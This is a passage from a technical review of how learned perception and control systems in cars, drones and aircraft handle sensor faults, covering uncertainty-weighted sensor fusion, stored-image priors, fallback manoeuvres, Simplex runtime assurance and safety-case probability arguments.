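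Dropout trains a network to handle missing data, but a lidar that places a van at 40 metres instead of 30 is supplying wrong data. If a degradation detector flags the lidar, software can blank the lidar's data, so that the network has a missing input, which it was trained to handle. This doesn't work when the detector misses the fault.

### Weighting data by estimated reliability

Blanking a whole camera because of one patch of mud wastes the rest of the image. Voting between sensors has a similar drawback, because it accepts or rejects each reading as a whole. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* presents a method, VG-SAF, that estimates the reliability of each part of the camera and lidar data separately. It works like this:

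1. Add an artificial fault to an image or a lidar scan. Record the damage at every point as a number M, from 0 for intact to 1 for destroyed.
2. Train one network per sensor to interpret the scene and also to estimate its own uncertainty, V, at every point. For damaged data, the target is the uncertainty for the clean data multiplied by e^(αM).
3. Multiply the features from each small area of the data by e^(−ηV), where training sets the positive number η. Uncertain areas then contribute little to the result.
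4. Divide trust between the camera and the lidar according to the uncertainty of each sensor's better areas. One patch of mud hardly affects this comparison. Neither sensor's share can fall below 15%.
5. Combine the weighted features and produce a path for the car, along with a number for the overall uncertainty.

With α = 3, a destroyed point should have about 20 times its normal uncertainty and a half-damaged point about 4.5 times. If η were 0.1, an intact area with V = 1 would keep 90% of its strength, and a damaged area with V = 20 would keep 14%.

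The team tested the method in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, with corrupted data in every frame. The table gives driving scores out of 100. TransFuser is an established network that fuses camera and lidar data without estimating the damage.

| Corrupted sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
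| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF outscored TransFuser by 10.5, 8.5 and 13.7 points. With only three runs per condition and a spread of 5 to 7 points between runs, the two smaller leads are less than twice their standard errors. VG-SAF scored higher in all three comparisons, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The scores are also low. With a corrupted camera, VG-SAF completed 91% of the route on average, but penalties for collisions and other infractions roughly halved its score. The study gives no score for clean data, so it is unclear how much of the poor driving the faults caused.

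A separate experiment switched off the weighting in the trained network. With about half of both sensors' data corrupted, the typical error in the planned path was about 1.3 metres without the weighting and 0.3 metres with it. This comparison probably favours the method, because the network was trained with the weighting on.

The reliability estimates can miss some faults. Of the 13 artificial faults, 12 raised the estimated uncertainty to at least 3.2 times its normal level, but a colour shift raised it only to 1.1 times. The team suggests that the network's image features barely respond to colour shifts, and does not know whether such shifts make the driving worse. They could matter at traffic lights, as they did for Baidu's Apollo.

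The method also handles total outages poorly because it can no longer work out which areas are reliable when a sensor's data are completely destroyed. Training normally holds the camera's share of trust near one half, and a total camera failure reduced it by only 0.11. The same failure of the lidar reduced the lidar's share by 0.47. The shares must add up to one, so when both sensors were corrupted and the estimated uncertainty of the lidar data rose faster, the damaged camera's share increased. The team recommends adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback for complete outages.

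### Stored images as a substitute

Stored information about a road can fill in details that a dirty camera misses. A map can show where a lane is, and a photograph taken on a clear day can show a stop sign that snow on the lens now hides. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) added such photographs to several end-to-end driving networks.

They took a Google Street View image every 5 metres along each lane and used an existing vision network to convert it into a short numerical description. The descriptions for about 6.5 square kilocmetres occupied 939 megabytes. During a drive, the system finds the car's current lane, follows the intended route ahead and retrieves 20 descriptions covering the next 100 metres. The driving network combines them with its live camera data. An additional component, the *gate*, controls how much the stored data influence the network. In one recorded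 scene, the car was about to turn left towards a pedestrian crossing that was not yet in its cameras' view. The network with stored descriptions planned a speed of 18 km/h, compared with 24 km/h for the network without them.

The team then placed transparent pictures of real lens dirt over the camera images. The table shows how much the score fell on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark of recorded and artificially generated scenes.

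| Dirt on the camera | Score lost without stored images | Score lost with stored images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fingerprints | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| Handprints | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| Frost | 22.9% | 21.6% |
| Light mud | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Heavy mud | 53.2% | 32.5% |
| Average | 20.6% | 13.9% |

Stored images helped most in heavy mud and hardly at all in frost. They cannot show a cyclist who is on the road now, so they can replace only the permanent part of the scene. They are also untested in a moving car.

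Retrieval depends entirely on the car's estimated location, so a spoofed satellite position could make the system retrieve images of the wrong street. Yeon and colleagues imitated this by retrieving image descriptions from 500 metres away. The network has learned default values to use when the stored images don't fit the scene. With the wrong images, 97% of its attention to stored data went to these defaults, compared with 29% normally. Its score fell from 48.6 to 45.3, still slightly above the 44.9 of the network without stored images. The score of a version without the defaults fell to 38.5. A smaller error, such as confusing two similar parallel streets, might be harder to recognise.

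### Limiting how sharply a controller reacts

A learned controller can respond to a tiny change in a reading with a large movement of the controls. Developers can discourage this with *smoothness penalties*, which add terms to the cost that training tries to minimise:

cost = tracking cost + λ₁ × (next command − command)² + λ₂ × (command for s′ − command for s)²

Here s is the current state and s′ is a slightly altered copy of it. The λ₁ term penalises sudden changes over time, and the λ₂ term penalises different responses to nearly identical states. A related method limits how much the command can change per unit of change in the input. If that limit is 2, a half-degree error in a measured angle can change the commanded elevator angle by at most 1 degree.

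The λ₁ term does not protect against a lasting bias, because a controller can follow a false reading smoothly. The other two methods limit the bias's effect, but they limit the response to a real change of the same size just as much.

Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, studied this trade-off with a neural flight controller that kept learning during a simulated flight. They used only the λ₁ term, because the other term requires many altered states at every step. They raised λ₁ while changes in the command exceeded a set limit and lowered it while the changes stayed below it, rather than fixing λ₁ in advance.

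Two of Li and van Kampen's three penalty settings made the average change in the control-surface command more than 100 times smaller than without a penalty. The third roughly doubled it until they added a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations. With one of the two successful settings, the penalty kept growing until the aircraft followed its target poorly at the peaks of the manoeuvre, and the tracking errors then caused new jumps in the commands. Li and van Kampen assumed noise-free measurements, so their results show that the penalties can smooth a controller's commands, but not that they help against sensor faults.

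### Learned flight controllers

Most of the learned fault-tolerant aircraft controllers described here deal with damaged parts or changed dynamics. If a rudder sticks, the sensors still measure the aircraft's motion correctly, and a controller can use those measurements to compensate. But if a sensor gives false readings, a controller that adapts in flight could respond as if the aircraft itself had changed and make unnecessary corrections.

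NASA and Boeing's F-15 programme addressed damage, and none of its tests involved false sensor readings. Its first flights, in 1999, used networks trained in advance to estimate how the aircraft responded to its controls. According to Emami and colleagues, networks that updated these estimates in flight followed in 2003, but the flight controls did not make full use of the results. A learning network adjusted the controls only in the flights from 2006 onwards.

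More recent controllers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a network improves by trial and error, usually in simulation. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller that keeps a quadcopter hovering after it loses one of its four propellers.

In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained controllers for a small uncrewed aeroplane in which the rudder or one of the ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft) could stick. Every controller received six numbers encoding which surface had stuck and at what angle. A plain network took these numbers as extra inputs. In two other designs, a second network used them to adjust the main network's internal calculations, so each fault effectively had its own controller.

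The team trained all the controllers with surfaces stuck at a fixed angle. It then tested them on stuck surfaces, including some at angles between those used in training, and on surfaces that moved erratically for 1 to 10 seconds, a fault not included in training. Each set of tests had 1,000 simulated flights.

| Controller | Largest distance from path, stuck rudder | Largest distance from path, moving rudder |
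| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 36.8 m | 159.9 m |
| Second network rescales the main network's intermediate values | 21.3 m | 26.7 m |
| Second network changes the main network's weights | 21.6 m | 29.9 m |

With a stuck rudder, the average peak error was 11.6 metres for the plain network and just under 10 metres for the others. Testing only stuck rudders would therefore have revealed little about how badly the plain network handled a moving one. The better designs were also sensitive to small choices. A mid-sized version of the design that changes the weights went more than 150 metres off its path, although both a smaller and a larger version worked.

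The simulations included ordinary sensor noise but no sensor faults, and the controllers always received exact information about which surface had failed and where. On a real aircraft, this information would have to come from another sensor or a diagnostic program. If that source were wrong, the controller might compensate for a fault that does not exist.

*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) includes sensor faults. It uses an *observer*, a program that predicts the drone's readings and compares them with the actual ones. The observer adds up the differences over time to estimate the size of the fault, then passes the estimate to a controller trained with reinforcement learning. For example, if the observer estimates that a gyroscope reads 2 degrees per second too high, the controller can allow for that error.

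The paper proves that the estimate converges to the true value if the fault is constant and nothing disturbs the system. For a slowly changing fault, the estimation error stays within limits. The paper leaves rapidly changing faults to future work, so its guarantees would not cover spikes like those on Qantas flight 72.

This is the only one of these controllers designed for false sensor readings, and the evidence for it comes from numerical simulations. Li and van Kampen also worked in simulation, as did Marquis and Farhood, who plan flight tests. The F-15 networks did fly, but the damage was simulated.

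### Faults outside the training list

Developers can only train on faults they have thought of, so the training may not help with others. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

The road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues are the best evidence that training can protect a network against more than the exact examples it saw. The fine-tuned network handled real mud, water and glare, but its training set included rough imitations of raindrops, sun glare and splattered dirt, so this mostly shows transfer from artificial to real versions of the same faults. The wet road is a better test of protection beyond the training examples, because no perturbation imitated a wet surface directly, although changes in brightness and contrast may have covered part of the effect. The wet road was also the mildest of the four conditions, and the only one in which the original network completed a run.

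VG-SAF also responded sensibly to damage more severe than in training and to generic patches that did not match any of its 13 artificial faults. But it hardly responded to colour shifts, which it had been trained on, so training on a fault doesn't guarantee that the network will recognise it.

The aeroplane controllers show that a network's design matters as well as the faults it trains on. They all trained on the same stuck surfaces, but the plain network handled moving surfaces far worse than the best alternatives did. PriorEye depends less on which faults it trains on, because its stored images do not change when the lens gets dirty. However, the weak result for frost shows that this independence has limits.

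A stricter test would leave an entire family of faults, such as every kind of blur, out of training and then test the network's driving with those faults present. Repeating this for each family would give developers a rough idea of how the network might handle a fault that nobody has listed. They would still need separate tests for delays, repeated frames and a camera that has turned on its mounting, because neither the steering network nor VG-SAF trained on these.

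### Costs in normal conditions

Lambertenghi and colleagues found no sign that training for faults makes a network worse when every sensor works, which could happen if, for example, the network learned to ignore fine detail that is useful in a clear image. Their fine-tuned network stayed slightly closer to its normal path and steered more steadily, though this result comes from three runs of each version.

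Yeon and colleagues report higher overall scores on clean images for all four driving networks they tested, but some of the measures combined in that score got worse. In the more difficult part of the benchmark, the strongest network's score for progress along the route rose from 59.0 to 70.5 when it used stored images, while its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 91.8 to 87.2. The method added only 9.3 milliseconds per decision in the version the team timed.

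Training on perturbed data can also teach a car to drive too fast. An altered image normally keeps the command that was correct for the clear image. This works for steering, because fog doesn't change where the road goes. But if the network also controls speed, it learns to drive through fog as fast as on a clear day. This problem did not arise in tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, because they kept the speed fixed.

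VG-SAF trains this way. Its target path comes from an automatic driver with perfect information about the simulated world, and the path stays the same however badly the team corrupts the sensor data. The network does output a higher overall uncertainty when the corruption is severe. The team proposes passing that value to a separate safety controller, which could slow the car.

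## Deciding what the vehicle does when it can no longer trust its sensors

A *fallback* is the action a system takes once it can no longer perform its normal function. A car might slow down when its sensor data look unreliable, and other fallbacks range from wiping a lens to making an emergency landing. Each needs some part of the vehicle to keep working, so engineers have to make sure a fallback doesn't depend on the part that has just failed.

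| Fallback | What must still work |
| --- | --- |
| Clean the sensor | The cleaning equipment, and a check that the data have recovered |
| Continue with lower speed or fewer functions | Enough sensing for the reduced task, and a realistic estimate of what is left |
| Hand over to a person | An available, alert person, and automation that can keep control in the meantime |
| Stop the car | Brakes, steering and knowledge of a clear path |
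| Land the aircraft | Attitude, speed control, height and a way to find a clear landing spot |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A monitor, a switch and a backup controller, all with usable readings |

### Cleaning the sensor

Waymo's fifth-generation taxis keep their sensors clean with water-repellent films, bodywork that guides air past the sensors, a pulsed air puffer and wipers, according to Waymo (2021). The sixth-generation system also has heating elements. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (Waymo, 2025) gives the purpose as keeping the car in service without having to pull over. The sixth generation has less than half as many cameras as the fifth, so each dirty lens presumably blocks more of the car's view. According to Waymo (2026), lidar and radar fill in when a camera's view is limited. None of these sources gives figures for how often cleaning works.

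Cleaning removes only what is on the outside, so it cannot fix a cracked lens, condensation behind the glass or a camera that has turned on its mounting. The car therefore needs to compare images from before and after cleaning. If the same patch is still there, it should try another fallback instead of wiping again.

Aircraft rely more on prevention. Airliners heat their pitot tubes to keep ice from forming, because nobody can reach a blocked tube in flight.

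### Continuing at lower speed or with fewer functions

A car should be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. If it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, its speed v must satisfy

0.5v + v²/10 ≤ detection range

With a sensor range of 100 metres, the car can drive at up to 105 km/h. If fog cuts the range to 40 metres, the limit falls to 64 km/h, and at 20 metres it is 43 km/h.

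*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) requires automated lane-keeping systems to limit their speed according to current conditions and what their sensors can detect. These systems can drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists while the driver does something else. They must also confirm their detection range in use, for example by detecting at least one object at or beyond the declared range after the car starts.

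The same regulation shows how a car can give up one function and keep another. Before changing lanes, a car that detects nobody behind it must assume that a vehicle is approaching just outside its rear detection range. The imaginary vehicle travels at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. If it starts braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, it must be able to stay at least one second's travel behind the car without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared.

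Suppose the car is driving at 100 km/h where the limit is 130. The imaginary vehicle then approaches 16.7 metres per second faster, and the car needs a rear detection range of

16.7 × 0.4 + 16.7²/(2 × 3) + 27.8 × 1 ≈ 81 metres

If mud cuts the sensor's range to 60 metres, the car is not allowed to change lanes, but it can keep driving in its current lane. It drives more cautiously because data are missing. In the simulations by Matos and colleagues, by contrast, the van whose lidar stopped sending data kept driving until it hit something.

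All of this fails if the car overestimates its remaining range, as it may with a silent fault. Slowing down can also be the wrong response even when the sensors work. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that one such incident, on 20 April 2026, involved an unoccupied car on a road with a 40 mph limit. The official description of the defect does not attribute the behaviour to any of the learned components in Waymo's driving system.

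### Handing over to a person

The United Nations lane-keeping rules set out what happens when a failure leaves the system unable to meet its requirements:

1. The system immediately asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration.
2. It keeps driving. It may slow down but normally doesn't stop.
3. After 4 seconds at most, it makes the warning more intense and adds a vibration or other physical signal.
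4. If the driver has still not responded, it starts to bring the car to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first request.

The car is allowed to begin stopping immediately after a severe failure, but losing a single sensor does not normally count as severe, so the car has to keep driving safely without it. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at the intended maximum of 4 metres per second squared then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the driver never responds and the car doesn't slow down earlier, it has to cover more than half a kilometre after the fault, which a car that depended on one forward-facing sensor could hardly do safely.

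The car must also monitor whether the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. These signs help detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but they don't show whether the driver understands what has gone wrong.

Ten seconds is the minimum wait, and some people will need longer. People can put a hand on the wheel quickly, but they can take minutes to diagnose a fault. The Lion Air crew who landed safely the evening before the crash took nearly four minutes to switch off the electric trim, although they were trained pilots already flying by hand. A driver who only has to follow the lane has an easier task, but may have been watching a film on the car's screen.

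Supervised systems don't have this waiting period, because they assume that the driver is already watching. But according to UN Regulation No. 171, drivers tend to trust a driver-assistance system more and supervise it less as it improves. A late warning, like those in the US investigation of Tesla, may then reach a driver who isn't ready for it. An airliner's autopilot can also disconnect without a grace period, but two pilots are on duty and the aircraft is usually far from any obstacle.

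A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, but a remote operator may help. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as originally adopted, allows the operator to order the car to stop or to confirm a manoeuvre it has proposed while stationary, but not to drive it. After an emergency stop, the operator may also have the car move to a better place at up to 6 km/h.

Remote help needs a data link and a usable view of the scene. If that view comes from the car's own cameras, mud on a lens that hides a cyclist from the car also hides the cyclist from the operator. The operator can also be wrong. In January 2026, a person in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" to a prompt from a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The NTSB found that the car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, though there was no crash. The case did not involve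 a known sensor fault, and the board's account does not establish whether a learned component contributed.

### Stopping a car

The automatic stop in the UN lane-keeping rules is called a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. The car switches on its hazard lights, brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared where possible, and stops where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be on the hard shoulder. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, although a failure or heavy traffic may keep the car in its own lane. Once stopped, the car must not move off without input from a person.

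Stopping in a live lane avoids the danger of driving on with unreliable sensors, but other traffic may hit the stopped vehicle. In October 2025, other vehicles hit Teslas that had stopped on freeways in Arizona and Florida, and both crashes were fatal. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports that a driver-assistance system had been active within 30 seconds of impact. The Florida report lists the system as engaged and the car's speed as zero.

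Nobody outside Tesla and the authorities can tell why the cars stopped. Tesla redacted the crash narratives and software versions, so it is unclear whether the cars were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or it may have stopped correctly because the driver was asleep or ill. Both Tesla systems use learned perception, but its role in these crashes is unknown.

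Rules for cars without any human backup are still being developed. A UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations notification (2026), one part, a draft regulation for approving automated driving systems, will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. It therefore cannot take effect before late January 2027.

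The new rules set out when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the car would normally stop and apply its parking brake. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking space. This flexibility makes sense because a car with a failing lidar may be safer stopping at once than searching for an exit.

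It also makes bad stops harder to count. In a comment on the draft, SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers would not have to report a car that completed its stop in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic while stopping. If that gap remains, regulators could record a stop in the middle of a freeway as a success.

### Keeping an aircraft in the air

An aeroplane in flight cannot stop and wait for help, because its wings need air moving over them. Every fallback therefore has to keep it under control until it lands, which may be hours later if the fault occurs over an ocean.

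Attitude is the indispensable measurement. An aeroplane flying at 100 metres per second with an unnoticed bank of 5 degrees turns by about 30 degrees every minute, and it starts to descend unless something raises the nose. Accelerometers alone can't reliably detect the bank, because in a balanced turn the combined effect of gravity and the turn points straight through the cabin floor, just as gravity does in level flight. The aircraft needs gyroscopes, or a pilot who can see the horizon, to distinguish a balanced turn from level flight.

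An aeroplane also has to fly faster than its stall speed and slower than the speed at which the air could damage it. If the airspeed readings are wrong, the crew or the software can hold a pitch angle and thrust setting known to give a safe speed, or estimate the airspeed from the physics of lift. Both methods need a correct attitude, so losing the inertial unit is usually worse than losing the pitot tubes. A software fallback also has to ignore the bad airspeed, because an autothrottle that keeps following it will soon change the thrust setting.

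A drone that can hover is somewhat closer to a car, because it can stop moving forward. But it still needs attitude readings many times a second to stay upright, and its battery limits how long it can wait.

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has a fallback that Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". According to FLYING, unexpected weather, an obstacle, other air traffic or, rarely, several system failures can trigger it. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to scan for a clear spot. Amazon tests this by simulating failures, including fog and blocked landing zones. The perception system may well use machine learning, since the drone uses computer vision, but Amazon does not specify this in its description.

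One such landing happened in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, after an MK30 leaving a customer's backyard after a delivery clipped an internet cable and damaged its propellers. No one was hurt. The landing shows that the fallback can work with damaged propellers, but not that it can work with bad sensors. It has not been established why the aircraft hit the cable or whether a learned component missed it.

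A fault in the altitude sensors would be harder to handle, because a drone has to measure its height in order to land. Amazon paused commercial flights from January to April 2025 because it had found that dust in Arizona could interfere with these sensors. To land when they are unreliable, a drone needs another source of height information, such as a second type of sensor or contact switches for the last few centimetres. Fog creates a similar problem if the drone has to use cameras to find a clear spot.

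### Dead reckoning

When a vehicle loses its satellite position, it can use its inertial readings to track its movement from the last reliable position. This method, called *dead reckoning*, needs no outside signal, so neither jamming nor fog affects it, but its errors grow over time.

With a constant accelerometer bias b, the speed error grows steadily from zero to bt over t seconds. Its average is ½bt, and multiplying that by the time gives the formula behind the earlier accelerometer example:

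position error = ½bt²

Doubling the time quadruples the error. By the same formula, the error reaches a limit e after a time of √(2e/b).

| Largest acceptable error | Time with a bias of 0.01 m/s² | Time with a bias of 0.001 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 m (keeping a lane) | 8 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 10 m (staying on a runway) | 45 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| 100 m (following a route in open airspace) | 2.4 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

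A vehicle can rely on an accelerometer that is ten times better for only about three times as long. A better accelerometer also helps little if the vehicle's attitude estimate is wrong, because part of gravity then looks like sideways acceleration. A tilt error of 0.06 degrees has the same effect as an accelerometer bias of 0.01 metres per second squared.

Over longer periods, a car can do better by counting wheel turns, which measures speed directly. At 20 metres per second, a 1% error in speed adds 0.2 metres of position error every second. After 40 seconds, the position error is 8 metres, the same as with the worse accelerometer. From then on, counting wheel turns is more accurate, provided the wheels don't slip.

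By these figures, a car on a straight road could just about stay in its lane while stopping by dead reckoning alone. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes 9 seconds, in which the larger bias shifts the estimated position by 0.4 metres. That is within the 0.85 metres that the car in the earlier steering example had to spare on each side. An error in heading matters more. If the heading is wrong by 1 degree when braking starts, the car ends up 2.8 metres to one side after the 163 metres it takes to stop, well into the next lane. Dead reckoning also gives only the car's own position, so it cannot show that the vehicle in front has started to brake.

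### Switching to a simpler controller

Some fallbacks are too urgent or too complicated to leave to the controller that may be causing the trouble. Engineers can add a second, simpler controller that takes over, an approach called *runtime assurance*. Its best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. It works like this:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, calculates a command.
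2. A backup controller continuously calculates its own command. It is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.
3. A monitor compares the vehicle's state with a safe boundary.
4. A switch sends the main controller's command to the actuators while the vehicle is inside the boundary. When the vehicle reaches it, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

The boundary must lie where the backup can still prevent an accident. If engineers place it correctly and the monitor, switch and backup all work, the main controller can produce any command without making the vehicle unsafe. This is attractive for learned components because complete verification of realistic ones is still out of reach, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The industry standard ASTM F3269 covers runtime assurance for aircraft functions too complex to verify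 by conventional means.

The Boeing 777 has a related arrangement with no learned component. As *Certified Control* (2021) explains, a complex controller flies the aircraft while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of the earlier design.

Verifying the backup in advance can also be difficult. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification with checks during operation, so that even the backup can be a neural network. They proved the design safe under its assumptions and used it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. A related method keeps the most recent safe trajectory in memory so that the vehicle can use it at any moment.

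### Setting the boundary early enough

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary van with a closing speed v of 20 metres per second. The backup controller needs 0.35 seconds before the brakes act and then slows the car at 6 metres per second squared. These are the values that the UN lane-keeping rules use for a vehicle cutting in ahead. The distance reading may be up to 4 metres too long. The monitor has to switch when the measured distance falls to

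0.35v + v²/(2 × 6) + 4 = 7 + 33.3 + 4 ≈ 44.3 metres

At 10 metres per second the boundary would be at 15.8 metres, and at 30 metres per second it would be at 89.5 metres. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a boundary that is safe in town would leave much too little room to stop on a motorway. A wet road also moves the boundary outwards. If the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the boundary at 20 metres per second is at nearly 78 metres.

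The margin has to cover errors in speed as well as distance. If the measured closing speed is 18 metres per second but the true speed is 20, the monitor calculates a boundary of 37.3 metres. Even with a perfect distance reading, the car hits the van at about 6 metres per second. Engineers could use a larger margin, but the backup would then interrupt normal driving more often. Every needless intervention carries risk, especially with another car close behind.

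### When the monitor and the backup use the faulty sensor

No sensible margin can compensate for a large silent fault. Suppose the lidar reads 10 metres too far and both the monitor and the backup depend on it. When the measured distance reaches 44.3 metres, the van is only 34.3 metres away. The monitor switches to the backup and the backup brakes, both as designed, but the car still hits the van at about 8.5 metres per second (31 km/h). Verifying their software more carefully would not prevent the collision, because the error comes from the lidar.

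With a separate radar, the monitor could switch to the backup at the correct distance of 44.3 metres. But if the backup still used the lidar's reading of 54.3 metres, it would calculate a deceleration of 4.2 metres per second squared when the car needs 5.4. The backup must therefore also use the radar, or brake at full strength regardless of the measured distance.

A false reading can also make a monitor intervene when nothing is wrong, as the A330's protective functions did on Qantas flight 72. An emergency controller with full authority over the brakes or elevators therefore needs at least as much protection against bad data as the main controller.

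*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also favours different algorithms or types of sensor over duplicates of the same one. It moves the Simplex idea from control to perception, where the learned part and the safety part can exchange information. For a car, the safety part might be a simple radar or lidar rule that detects large obstacles without identifying them. Such a rule would make the car brake for some harmless objects and might miss a small animal.

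The car can also follow a safe stopping path that it calculated and stored before the lidar failed, using dead reckoning for a few seconds without new lidar data. However, the stored path does not account for anything that moves into it afterwards, and the car has to detect that the lidar has failed. If every available sensor reports the same wrong distance, the monitor will not switch to the stored path, and the car will continue as normal.

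## Judging whether the system is safe enough to operate

No set of monitors and fallbacks covers every fault, so an assessor has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessor may work for a regulator, a certification company or the manufacturer. The main document they examine is the *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. A taxi company with a good safety case for dry city streets needs more evidence before its cars drive in snow.

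A safety case naturally starts with the list of faults. For each fault, it should give a test result, a detector, a fallback and the remaining risk. Putting these in a table makes gaps easy to find, because a fault without a detector leaves an empty cell.

### One fault as a worked row

In a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, GE researchers Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical aircraft that uses neural networks to stay on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The aircraft has one camera on its nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own network, which, like TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A conventional flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

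Suppose a mechanic replaces the right-wing camera and leaves it turned slightly to one side. The severity, the training requirement and the alarm in this table come from the GE study, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Part of the row | Entry for a turned right-wing camera |
| --- | --- |
| Worst effect | Wrong steering during landing, rated catastrophic |
| Prevention | Training images that include all known variations of this kind |
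| Test result | Largest distance from the centreline in simulated landings, for a range of camera angles |
| Detector | An alarm when the three estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles |
| Fallback | Steer by the two cameras that agree; otherwise the pilot takes over |
| Remaining risk | Angles too small to trigger the alarm; one mistake that turns all three cameras alike |

An assessor can now check whether the entries are consistent. If the alarm's threshold for "disagree" is 3 degrees of heading, the simulated landings must include errors just below 3 degrees, because these don't trigger the alarm and can last for the whole landing. With TaxiNet's steering formula, a constant heading error of that size moves the aircraft 1.8 metres off the centreline, which is harmless on a wide runway. But a turned camera also distorts the distance estimate, so the formula can't replace the simulated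 landings.

The alarm's condition, that "all three" inputs disagree, could also mean that no two of them match. Under that reading, one turned camera would not trigger the alarm, and the aircraft could fly for months with only two good cameras. Someone or something must also act on the alarm. Paul and colleagues consider a version in which no human can override the autopilot, where an alarm that only makes an announcement would not change the aircraft's course.

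The remaining risk can be expressed as a number. Suppose one landing in 100,000 takes place with a turned camera, the alarm misses 1% of these cases, and the pilot fails to correct 10% of the missed ones. The probability of an accident is then

0.00001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million landings. Each factor needs evidence. The multiplication is also valid only if each figure takes account of what has already gone wrong. A pilot who corrects 90% of ordinary steering errors may do worse in the cases the alarm misses, because nothing has warned them.

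### Why testing cannot show the targets

Aircraft regulators classify *failure conditions* by their effect and require more serious ones to be rarer. The table shows the usual limits for large airliners. The letters are *design assurance levels*, which set how rigorously engineers must develop and check the parts involved.

| Failure condition | Usual limit on average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
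| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |

A condition with no safety effect has level E and no limit. Expectations are lower for some other aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) suggests that level D may be enough for a system on a small drone, even if the system's failure could cause loss of control.

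No test programme can demonstrate the strictest limit directly. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log those hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

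Even a long service record is far too short to show that a failure rate is within the limit. If Airbus A330s and A340s had flown their 28 million hours without the Qantas flight 72 failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would still have been about one in 10 million per hour, 100 times the limit.

The same formula works for cars, with miles in place of hours. After 200 million miles without a particular kind of failure, roughly the distance Waymo has driven, a company could claim a failure rate below 1.5 per 100 million miles. That claim also assumes the cars' software and surroundings stayed much the same.

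Simulated hours are cheaper than real ones, but they are evidence of safety only if the simulator produces realistic faults at realistic rates. A billion simulated hours without repeated spikes in the angle-of-attack data would not have revealed the flaw in the A330's software.

### How architecture and analysis fill the gap

Engineers instead divide the system into parts whose failure rates they can measure. Suppose a function fails dangerously only if two separate channels fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the channels are independent, the combined probability is

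0.00001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000001

or one in 10 billion per hour. Showing the rate for one channel takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a manufacturer can collect by running many units at once.

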